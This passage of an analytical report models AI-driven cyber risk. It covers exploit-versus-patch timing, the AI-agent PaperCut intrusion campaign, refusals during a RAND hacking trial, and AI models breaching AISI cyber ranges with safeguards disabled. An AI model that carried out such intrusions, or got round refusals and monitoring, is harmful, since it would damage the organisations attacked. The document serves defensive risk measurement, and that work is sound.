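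The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A few extreme estimates partly explain their very high average, and they disagreed most about quantities. One expert gave a value for a factor that was only a third of the baseline, perhaps without considering the baseline. Nine people are too few to settle how many attacks criminals would launch, but their answers make it risky to treat 250 as an upper limit.

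*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some support for using language models as simulated experts. It compared the estimates of language-model panels with known results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. But the panels were predicting which tasks an AI system can complete, not how criminals will use their time, so these correlations are little evidence that the panels can estimate the number of attempts.

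The AI levels are out of date as well. The level for October 2025 relied on a Cybench result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the estimate of attempts relied on BountyBench, whose leaderboard did not yet include newer models. The best performer there, OpenAI's older o3 model, found 12.5% of the flaws. The researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimated the effect of the AI available at the time as a result.

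AI has improved a great deal since then. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months would increase capabilities roughly eightfold in the 14 months to December 2026. The estimate of 250 attempts is therefore a better guide to current AI than 215, although AI that completes every task in two benchmarks from 2025 may still be less capable than today's best models.

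Greater capability doesn't immediately lead to more attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet was released without causing a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that willingness, money or safeguards still limit attackers. But a rise from 200 to 250 ransomware attempts per group, or even a doubling, would not look like a catastrophe, so we can infer little from the argument about the number of attempts.

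### Multiplying estimates or asking directly

One commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its work posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that cybersecurity experts would give better answers if asked directly how much damage a new AI model would cause in a year. In this commenter's view, multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the success probability and the damage adds little information and leaves out how the factors affect one another. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may try it. As losses grow, defenders spend more on security, and attackers run out of easy targets.

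SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and to agree on. It also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that this might not apply to its own models. When experts estimate only the total, each may have a different attack in mind. Estimating the factors separately also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to do about it.

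The commenter was not persuaded that agreement on narrow questions is an advantage. Experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree about how to combine the factors, and multiplying them in SaferAI's chosen way hides that disagreement. SaferAI accepted that its models are static and that a single number of attempts per attacker does not capture how criminals respond to success. It could link the factors mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the result worse. It hopes to use both methods and check one against the other.

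It is hard to measure the effect of speed without separate factors, because an estimate of total damage doesn't show how much of it comes from additional attempts. The commenter's objection still matters, because the effect of extra attempts depends on the links between the factors that the multiplication leaves out. SaferAI could have experts estimate the most important link directly by asking them how much longer a group would remain active if it made 200 attempts a year instead of 400. Arrest records could help check their answers. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with data on real incidents, so whether criminals with AI make 215, 250 or 800 attempts a year remains a matter of judgment.

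## Exploits against patches: a race with data

Researchers can seldom tell when a plot or an intruder's preparation began. They have better records for software flaws, because software companies publish the dates of their fixes and security companies record when they first see an attack. We can use these dates to estimate how much time attackers have gained and how many systems are still vulnerable when they strike.

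### Disclosure, patch and exploit

Disclosure is the moment the public learns of a software flaw, usually from the maker's advisory or an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and an exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of it. The maker often publishes the advisory and the patch on the same day, but each customer still has to install the patch.

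Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before the software's maker knows about it, and an n-day once a patch is public. A patch can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see roughly where the flaw was. Turning that comparison into an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. If AI does it in hours, customers have less time to install the patch before attacks begin.

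### How many systems are still open

Suppose that customers install a patch at a constant rate, so that the number of open systems halves every H days. The share still open after t days is

U(t) = 2^(−t/H)

This is the same exponential curve as for the café glasses, written with a half-life instead of a hazard rate. If the half-life H is 30 days, 48% of systems are still unpatched when an exploit appears on day 32. The next table adds two shorter half-lives.

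| Exploit appears after | Half-life 30 days | Half-life 7 days | Half-life 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 48% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 5 days | 89% | 61% | 18% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 71% |
| 10 hours | 99% | 96% | 87% |

If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, moving the exploit from day 32 to day 5 almost doubles the number still open to attack. Moving it from day 5 to hour 10 is a twelvefold speed-up but adds only 11%. An instant exploit would add no more than another 1%.

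The share of systems still open depends only on the ratio of t to H, so if an exploit arrives twice as fast, defenders can keep the share the same by patching twice as fast. Quick patching also makes the attacker's speed matter again. With a two-day half-life, an exploit that arrives after ten hours instead of five days raises the open share from 18% to 87%, nearly five times as many systems.

Attackers may keep using an exploit for months, so how long systems stay open also matters. With a 30-day half-life, a system stays open for an average of 43 days after the patch comes out. The average system is exposed to the exploit for 39 days if the exploit appears on day 5, 43 days if it appears within ten hours, and 50 days if attackers had it a week before the patch. By this measure, attackers keep gaining from an earlier exploit even after the open share has reached 100%. The extra time helps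 an attacker who works through victims slowly, but it makes little difference to one who can attack every open system in two days.

The share of systems still unpatched can enter a risk model in two places. If attackers try every system, patched or not, it is part of the success probability, p. If they scan the internet first and attack only unpatched systems, it limits the number of attempts. Including it in both places would count the same patching twice.

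### Minus seven days, 44 days and ten hours

The best-known time-to-exploit series comes from Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). It measures the time from the release of the patch to the first observed attack, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026). The mean was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. Kutscher estimates −7 days for 2025.

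If the share of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, the fall in time to exploit from 63 days to 5 would have raised the share still unpatched when an exploit arrives from 23% to 89%. By 2023, attackers had therefore gained most of what they could from exploiting patched flaws sooner.

Other figures in circulation seem to contradict this series, but they measure different things:

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
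|---|---|---|---|
| −7 days in 2025 (Mandiant) | release of the patch | first observed attack | mean |
| 44 days in 2025 (Flashpoint) | public disclosure | use in real attacks | described only as an average |
| 10 hours (FoxxeLabs) | public disclosure | first working exploit | median |

The 44 days come from the security company Flashpoint, whose average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Mandiant's average for 2020 was also 44 days, so the two companies' figures for that year differed by a factor of 17. To average 745 days, Flashpoint's sample must include flaws that attackers first exploited more than two years after disclosure. A few such flaws can raise a mean sharply, so the choice of which flaws to count may affect the average more than any change in the attackers' speed.

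The ten-hour figure deserves little weight. FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* attributes it to *M-Trends 2026*, but the figure appears in neither Kutscher's summary of that report nor Help Net Security's account. It also measures the time until the first working exploit, which a researcher may write as a demonstration and nobody may ever use in an attack, so it is not a time-to-exploit as this reference uses the term.

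FoxxeLabs also states that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed flaws within 24 hours. With about 10,000 disclosures a month, that would mean some 2,800 newly exploited flaws a month, but GTIG counts about 18. The percentage must therefore be a share of exploited flaws, not of all disclosed flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar figure from the security company VulnCheck, which found that attackers used 28.96% of the known exploited flaws of 2025 on or before the day of disclosure, up from 23.6% in 2024. VulnCheck counts from the day the CVE entry appears, and its researcher Patrick Garrity acknowledges that the reality is more complex.

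### How an average time can be negative

A zero-day has a negative time-to-exploit, because the first attack comes before the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, three of them before the patch, which is close to VulnCheck's share. Those three attacks begin 60, 40 and 10 days before the patch, and the other seven begin 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 days after it. The mean time-to-exploit is −7 days, but the median is 2.5 days, and customers have at least a day to install seven of the ten patches.

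With a 30-day half-life, an average of 92% of systems would be open when each of these ten exploits appeared. An analyst who put the mean of −7 days into the formula would assume 100%. The gap is small, but it would grow if customers patched faster. With a two-day half-life, the true average would be 49%.

The size of a negative time has little to do with how fast attackers work. If it took 160 days instead of 60 for anyone to notice the longest secret attack and for the maker to release a patch, the mean would fall from −7 to −17 days, although the attackers had done nothing sooner. The mean can also rise when AI helps attackers, which looks like a slowdown. If AI let them exploit five more flaws, each one day after its patch, the mean over all fifteen would rise from −7 to −4.3 days.

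Something similar may be happening in 2026. In GTIG's count, zero-days made up about three quarters of exploited flaws in 2025 but only about 60% in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck put the 2025 share much lower, at 29%, so the two companies must be using very different lists. GTIG's list will tend to give a negative average simply because it contains so many zero-days.

### Counting only the flaws that attackers exploit

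A flaw enters these averages only once somebody has seen an attack, so a series that groups flaws by year of disclosure will appear to speed up in the most recent years even if nothing has changed. Suppose that attackers take 100 days on average to exploit the flaws they eventually exploit, and that these times follow an exponential distribution. An analyst who looks on 31 December at the flaws disclosed evenly through that year will miss many of the slow ones, and those already exploited will average about 67 days. If the analyst returns a year later, the average for the same group of flaws will be 97 days.

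The averages also exclude the flaws that attackers ignore. Rapid7, another security company, counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The number of newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40, or one for every 200 serious disclosures. A randomly chosen serious flaw is therefore very unlikely to come under attack within a week, even if the mean time to exploitation among exploited flaws is negative. But defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

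Better detection can shorten the times too. If investigators find an earlier attack in old records, the date of first known use becomes earlier, and the flaw may change from an n-day to a zero-day. Google's review of zero-days in 2025 covers only those that somebody detected and disclosed. It counts 90, within the range of 60 to 100 a year over the previous five years.

The date of the first attack may be a poor guide to when most victims are attacked. According to Help Net Security, the three flaws that Mandiant met most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups exploited one of them, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, before Microsoft released a patch, and three more did so afterwards. Prompt patching could have protected customers from those three.

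### How fast organisations patch

The half-life of 30 days is hypothetical, and the available figures suggest it is optimistic. xm4ch1ne puts the time to fix serious flaws at about 48 to 76 days and shows it staying flat while the time-to-exploit fell. TechTarget cites Statista research in which organisations delayed patching critical flaws by an average of 165 days. If patching follows an exponential curve, these averages correspond to half-lives of about 33 to 53 days for the first source and 114 days for the second.

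A single half-life also hides large differences between organisations. Suppose half of all systems update almost automatically, with a half-life of two days, and the other half are neglected, with a half-life of 90 days. On day 32, 39% of systems are still open to an exploit, nearly all of them neglected. On day 5, 57% are open, and at ten hours, 93%. Attacking at ten hours instead of on day 5 adds far more than the 11% it adds in the simple model, because many of the careful organisations have not yet finished patching. Attackers already fast enough to reach the neglected systems can therefore still gain from more speed if they want better-defended victims.

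Software makers now press customers to patch faster. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026) reports that Microsoft advises companies to defer Windows security updates by less than three days, and to set a deadline of zero or one day after that. A company that followed this advice would be largely safe from an exploit that appeared five days after an update's release. But if it waited two days before starting to patch, all its computers would be open to an exploit that appeared within ten hours. Exploits that arrive in hours instead of days would therefore greatly increase this company's exposure, but would add little to that of a company that takes two months to patch.

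Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes attack timelines as getting shorter. Microsoft expects AI to speed up defence as well, and recommends that security teams report how quickly they reduce the danger rather than how many patches they have installed. In the model, this means measuring H. A team that installs twice as many patches because there are twice as many flaws has not shortened H.

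Some organisations can't patch within hours because an untested update may stop a hospital or a factory from working. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends that they agree in advance on temporary measures, such as cutting off public access to an affected system while they test the patch. If such measures protect half of the unpatched systems on the first day, they halve the exposed share, however early the exploit arrives.

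### More exploits as well as earlier ones

DeSouza, writing for Google in April 2026, argues that the gap between disclosure and attack has largely vanished, and that the main worry is now how many exploits organisations will face at once. The patch-race model supports this, at least for organisations that patch slowly. Once almost all systems are still unpatched when the exploit arrives, faster attackers can do more harm mainly by exploiting more flaws.

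Data for 2026 point in that direction. Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a GTIG study published in September, conclude that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives their main figures:

| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
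|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| of which zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| of which n-days | 2.5 | 7 |

The n-day figures are the differences between the other two rows. N-days nearly tripled and account for 60% of the increase. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August but averaged about nine a month otherwise, little more than in 2025.

For comparison, suppose attackers also cut the time-to-exploit for patched flaws from five days to ten hours. With a 30-day half-life, the number of open systems per flaw would rise by a factor of 1.11, while the number of exploited flaws would rise by a factor of 1.7. If each flaw affected equally many systems, attackers would have 1.9 times as many openings. By the logarithmic method of Murray and colleagues, the earlier exploits would account for only about 16% of that increase.

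The two effects may have the same cause. An attacker who needs four hours instead of two weeks to write an exploit can strike sooner and write many more exploits in a year. A modeller who looked only at how much sooner attacks come would conclude that the time saved hardly matters.

Rapid7, however, found that the number of exploited flaws was roughly steady. It counted 40 in the second quarter, or about 13 a month, compared with GTIG's 18. The companies cover different months and keep different lists, and with numbers this small, one busy month can change the trend. The doubling of disclosures is much better established. GTIG counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

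More disclosures can also slow defenders down. Suppose a team can install 100 patches a month and the number it needs to install rises from 90 to 180 a month. Unless it hires people or automates the work, its backlog grows by 80 patches every month. If the half-life rises from 30 to 60 days as a result, 94% of systems are still open to an exploit on day 5, instead of 89%, but the average time a system stays open doubles from 43 days to 87. The team can avoid much of this by installing the most urgent patches first, if it correctly guesses which those are.

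### The PaperCut campaign

One attack in 2026 left an unusually complete record. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* describes how an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to attack PaperCut, a program schools and companies use to manage printing. GreyNoise runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract attackers and had been tracking one of this attacker's servers since July.

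PaperCut published its advisory on 27 August. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the old and new versions of the program. AI agents compared the versions, then developed and tested exploits, while other agents listed possible targets. At 18:39, just under four hours later, the attacker broke into a real system in Australia. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second company's account based on files recovered from the campaign, also dates the earliest activity to 31 August.

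The full campaign began at 08:30 the next day. Hundreds of AI agents, running on a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software, broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had entered at least 440 systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The record speed is a poor guide to the pace of the campaign, because at that rate the agents would have entered about 1,500 organisations in the first hour instead of 78.

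This attacker's time-to-exploit, counted from the advisory, was more than four days, although the work took less than four hours. If the number of vulnerable systems halved every 30 days, about 91% would still have been open to attack on 31 August. Had the attacker started on the day of the advisory, almost 100% would have been. The attacker therefore lost more targets by starting late than through the hours spent on the work, so AI could have added little by shortening that work.

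GreyNoise doesn't estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, so the speed-up factor is unknown. If the work had taken two weeks, the first break-in would have come on day 18, when 66% of systems would still have been open. AI would then have given the attacker 38% more open systems at the first break-in. It probably helped more by increasing the number of victims one attacker could handle at once.

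The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, but obtained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations, or 3%. These takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. The attacker left other victims alone for days or had not returned to them when GreyNoise last looked, so the 3% partly reflects a lack of follow-up. It also reflects ordinary defences, such as a web firewall that stopped the attack on at least one server. GreyNoise concludes that traditional hardening still helps against AI agents.

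Speed also made the campaign harder to control. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them. An attacker who wants to avoid the attention of particular governments may therefore have reason to slow the agents down and have a person check the targets.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An early exploit does not always lead to mass attacks. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Many people feared that attackers using AI would outpace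 the patches, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

A leak of this kind can let attackers start work before the patch exists. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what it was about. Until recently, a vague rumour was of little use to most attackers. If AI can turn one into an exploit, customers are also exposed while the software maker prepares the patch, and those who install it on the day of release may still be too late.

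SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October, five days after the PHP patches, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation. With a 30-day half-life, 89% of affected systems would still have been unpatched then, so a shortage of vulnerable systems probably did not limit the attackers.

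Several things could explain the difference from PaperCut. Website owners had public warning and could restrict access without waiting for a patch, and hosting companies may have updated many sites at once. The exploit may also have worked less reliably on ordinary websites than on decoys. Some attackers may have succeeded without anyone noticing by 26 October, especially if they were trying to hide a theft.

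Both cases would count as fast exploitation in a table of times-to-exploit that includes attacks on decoys, but one had at least 395 victims and the other had no reported mass exploitation in its first five days. To estimate annual risk from exposure, a model therefore needs the share of open systems that attackers break into, which time-to-exploit does not measure.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

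Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025. Of that fall, 31 days had occurred by 2021–22, essentially before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 58 days by 2023, when AI models could still do little of the work of writing an exploit. At most 12 days, or 17% of the fall, came after 2023. Even those 12 days do not simply reflect faster attacks, because both averages after 2023 are negative and depend heavily on how long zero-days stay secret.

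Causes other than AI also shortened the gap between disclosure and widespread attacks throughout this period. deSouza notes that Chinese espionage groups have become better at developing exploits quickly and passing them to other groups. Help Net Security describes AI's role in the attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 as incremental.

The evidence for an effect of AI is stronger in 2026. The PaperCut files show agents doing the work, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. The growth in n-days is also what one would expect if AI helped attackers study patches. But Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes GTIG's researchers as saying only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches than to discover new zero-days.

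Attackers also had more patches to study, since disclosures doubled during the same months. Part of that increase comes from defenders who use AI to look for flaws. For example, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Nobody has shown that these groups needed AI to exploit it. GTIG regards confirmed attacks on flaws discovered by AI as an early sign, not yet a trend.

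A better test would follow every flaw patched in a given month, including those that nobody attacks, and record the share exploited after one day, one week and three months. If AI mainly makes attackers faster, the one-day and one-week shares should rise much more than the three-month share. If attackers are exploiting more flaws at the same pace, all three should rise by about the same factor. Comparing flaws of similar severity in similar products would reduce the effect of the growing number of disclosures.

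## Measuring how much time AI saves an attacker

Estimating the speed-up factor c requires knowing how long the same work takes with and without AI, but records of real attacks usually contain only one of these times. The PaperCut files, for example, give only the time with AI. SaferAI asked experts to estimate the values it could not measure. Controlled studies can measure both times if enough people finish the work.

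### People who never finish

Suppose researchers give 20 people the same hacking task and a limit of eight hours. Ten work without AI, and two of them finish, after 3 and 5 hours. The other ten have AI, and six of them finish, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 hours. The AI group has at least as many finishers at every point, with two against one after three hours, three against two after five hours, and six against two at the end. But the finishers average 4 hours without AI and 5 hours with it, so comparing those averages gives c = 0.8, as if AI slowed people down. The AI group's average is higher because it includes people who finished late, while the slower people without AI did not finish within the limit and are left out of their group's average.

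Even when the comparison gets the direction of the effect right, it can understate its size. Suppose finishing times are exponential and average 36 hours without AI and 18 hours with it, so that c is 2. The people who finish within eight hours would average 3.9 hours without AI and 3.7 hours with it, a ratio of only 1.04. The time limit hides most of the gain because no finisher in either group can take longer than eight hours.

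If a person runs out of time, we still know that they needed more than eight hours. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. The standard way to include such cases is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the survival function, here the share of people who have not finished at each point in time. Each time somebody finishes, the analyst multiplies the current share by the fraction of those still working who did not finish at that moment.

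If everyone stays to the end, the curve shows the share of people who haven't finished. The method becomes useful when people leave early. Suppose one of the four people with AI who didn't finish had left after five hours. Six people are still working when the next one finishes at hour six, so the curve falls from 70% to 70% × 5/6 = 58%. The last two finishers bring it down to 47% and then 35%. The estimated share who finish within eight hours is therefore 65% instead of 60%, because the method assumes that the person who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If that person left because they were stuck, 65% is too high.

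The original data, in which nobody leaves early, give very different speed-up factors depending on the measure:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of finishers | 4 hours | 5 hours | 0.8 |
| Restricted mean time, up to 8 hours | 7.2 hours | 6.2 hours | 1.2 |
| Time by which 20% have finished | 5 hours | 3 hours | 1.7 |
| Median from a Weibull model | 14.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 2.0 |
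| Median from an exponential model | 25.0 hours | 7.2 hours | 3.5 |

The restricted mean time is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the eight-hour limit. It counts everyone who did not finish as having taken eight hours, so it requires no assumption about what would have happened later. By this measure, AI saved an average of one hour within the limit. The ratio of the restricted means, 1.2, is not an estimate of c. In the exponential example, where c is 2, that ratio would be only 1.11.

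A time ratio compares how long each group takes to reach the same share of finishers. The ratio of 1.7 comes directly from the two curves, but only two people finished without AI, so the comparison can't go beyond 20%. Accelerated failure time models extend it by assuming a distribution of finishing times. They use the exact time of each finisher and, for everyone else, the probability of still being unfinished after eight hours. In the exponential model, the average finishing time is the total hours worked divided by the number of finishers, which is 72/2 = 36 hours without AI and 62/6 = 10.3 hours with it. The Weibull model lets the chance of finishing rise over time, and its best fit gives c = 2.0. Both models extrapolate when the slower unaided people would have finished, and eight hours of data can't show which extrapolation is better.

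Chance adds even more uncertainty. In the exponential model, the standard error of ln c is approximately √(1/2 + 1/6), where 2 and 6 are the numbers of finishers in the two groups. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 3.5 runs from 0.7 to 17. Adding people who don't finish barely narrows the interval. A study would need about 33 finishers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of speed.

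The eight unaided people who ran out of time may also have been unable to do the task at all. In that case, AI raised the share of capable people from 20% to 60%, and c has no meaning for the people AI made capable. A longer test could distinguish the two explanations. If AI doubles everyone's speed, about six of the ten unaided people should finish within 16 hours, because six finished in eight hours with AI. If AI makes people capable, only two should finish, even with the extra time.

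### The RAND trial of hacking tasks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted tasks in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of them had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack.

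AI did little to help people complete whole chains, and the estimated gains were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. Both compare only people who finished, so they could easily be too high or too low. If AI also enabled slower people to finish, as in the example above, the true speed-up may be larger. But if AI users who made slow progress were more likely to give up, the figures would overstate the speed-up. The results are a reason to think that AI saves time, but they are weak evidence of how much.

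Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than speeding up every later step. A repeat attacker may get this gain only once. Suppose learning takes 40 hours and each attack takes another 10. If AI halves the learning time, the first attack is ready after 30 hours instead of 50, but every later attack still takes 10 hours. Applying the first attack's speed-up to every attack would overstate the increase in the attempt rate.

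The models' safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the speed-up from AI with safeguards. An attacker using a model without safeguards might save more time.

These results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck. The human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

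For a skilled attacker who would need more than eight hours without AI, the agents would make the work at least eight times as fast. It is unclear whether more time would have helped most of the people in the trial, so the agents gave them a new ability rather than a measurable speed-up. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on what a different model had already done to the target, which saved time and money. Researchers who want to time each attack separately need to restore the target between runs.

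A further problem in studies without random assignment is that AI users may differ from non-users in ways that affect the results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour competition in which about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The AI advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that set up agents may have been more skilled or more committed.

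### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with AI as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes, and participants received no technical guidance. The AI models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

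Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a completion rate 10 percentage points lower with AI to one 7 points higher. The upper end is below the ten-point increase that Righetti sets as a threshold, although that threshold is for science and engineering graduates working for up to three months.

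The trial was much harder than its designers expected. They had assumed completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, getting 33 finishers without AI would take about 500 people in that group alone. The restricted mean time for the core tasks was 52 days out of 53 in both groups, mainly because 144 of the 153 people never finished. The matching times are therefore not precise evidence that AI saved no time.

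Only one task, growing cells, had enough finishers to measure speed. In that task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The restricted mean time was 33 days with AI and 39 without it, a difference of six days (95% confidence interval one to eleven). The median times were 31 and 45 days. The time without AI was therefore 1.2 times as long by restricted mean and 1.5 times as long by median, but neither ratio applies to the whole project. This was the only one of the five tasks with a significant difference in restricted mean time, so this result may overstate the typical benefit.

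Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of overall efficiency rather than a direct measure of working speed, because participants could work on several tasks in parallel. Someone who spent a week on another task would appear slow at growing cells. The times also include waiting for cells to grow, which AI can't shorten.

For some tasks, the speed-up depended on what counted as finishing. In the DNA assembly task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it. But the models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. A study that measured time only to the first request would have found a speed-up in work that people then had to repeat. Across the four main tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests real progress, but many of those people might still never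 have finished.

Twenty-five people left or attended too few sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures when comparing completion rates, but for the time analysis they planned to treat people who left as unfinished from that point on. As with the person who goes home after five hours, this is reasonable only if leaving was unrelated to poor progress.

Computer-only studies are easier to run but cover less of the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from outside science and engineering for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a technical background for coding and longer computer tasks. A speed-up in such tasks could help model the design stage but not laboratory work.

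### AI agents in a simulated network

AI agents can carry out a whole intrusion on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing. Researchers can repeat the same attack many times, which is rarely possible with people. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The seven failures count as unfinished attempts, limited by computing rather than hours.

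By December, models had beaten a much harder range, which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the hardened network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate, but a true rate of 78% would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

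Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model was 2.8 times as fast as the older one. This ratio isn't c, because calculating c requires knowing how long human attackers need for the same network.

The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. But an attacker can start several runs at once and stop when the first succeeds. Twelve simultaneous runs would have produced a result in about five hours for roughly $600 to $700, so the fastest time matters if the attacker can afford several runs. On a real network, though, twelve simultaneous intrusions would be easier to notice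 than one.

Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer systems, so the times omit some of the work AISI had intended. One Windows protection for stored passwords was switched off, and the systems lacked patches released since September. The models only had to recover one administrator's scrambled password, whereas a criminal would still have to steal data or install ransomware. AISI notes, however, that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

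### Why a range without defenders can't measure detection

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but nobody watched for the intruder or responded to alarms. The 100% success rate there is therefore the chance of success when no defender intervenes, not the success probability p against a company with security staff.

The two median times show how large the difference could be. Suppose that detection times are exponential and response times are fixed, as in the earlier example of time-based security, and that every run takes the median time. Defenders would stop the following shares of attacks:

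| Defenders | GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours | GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Detection 12 hours on average, response 20 hours | 85% | 0% |
| Detection 12 hours on average, response 1 hour | 97% | 70% |
| Detection 1 hour on average, response 1 hour | almost 100% | almost 100% |

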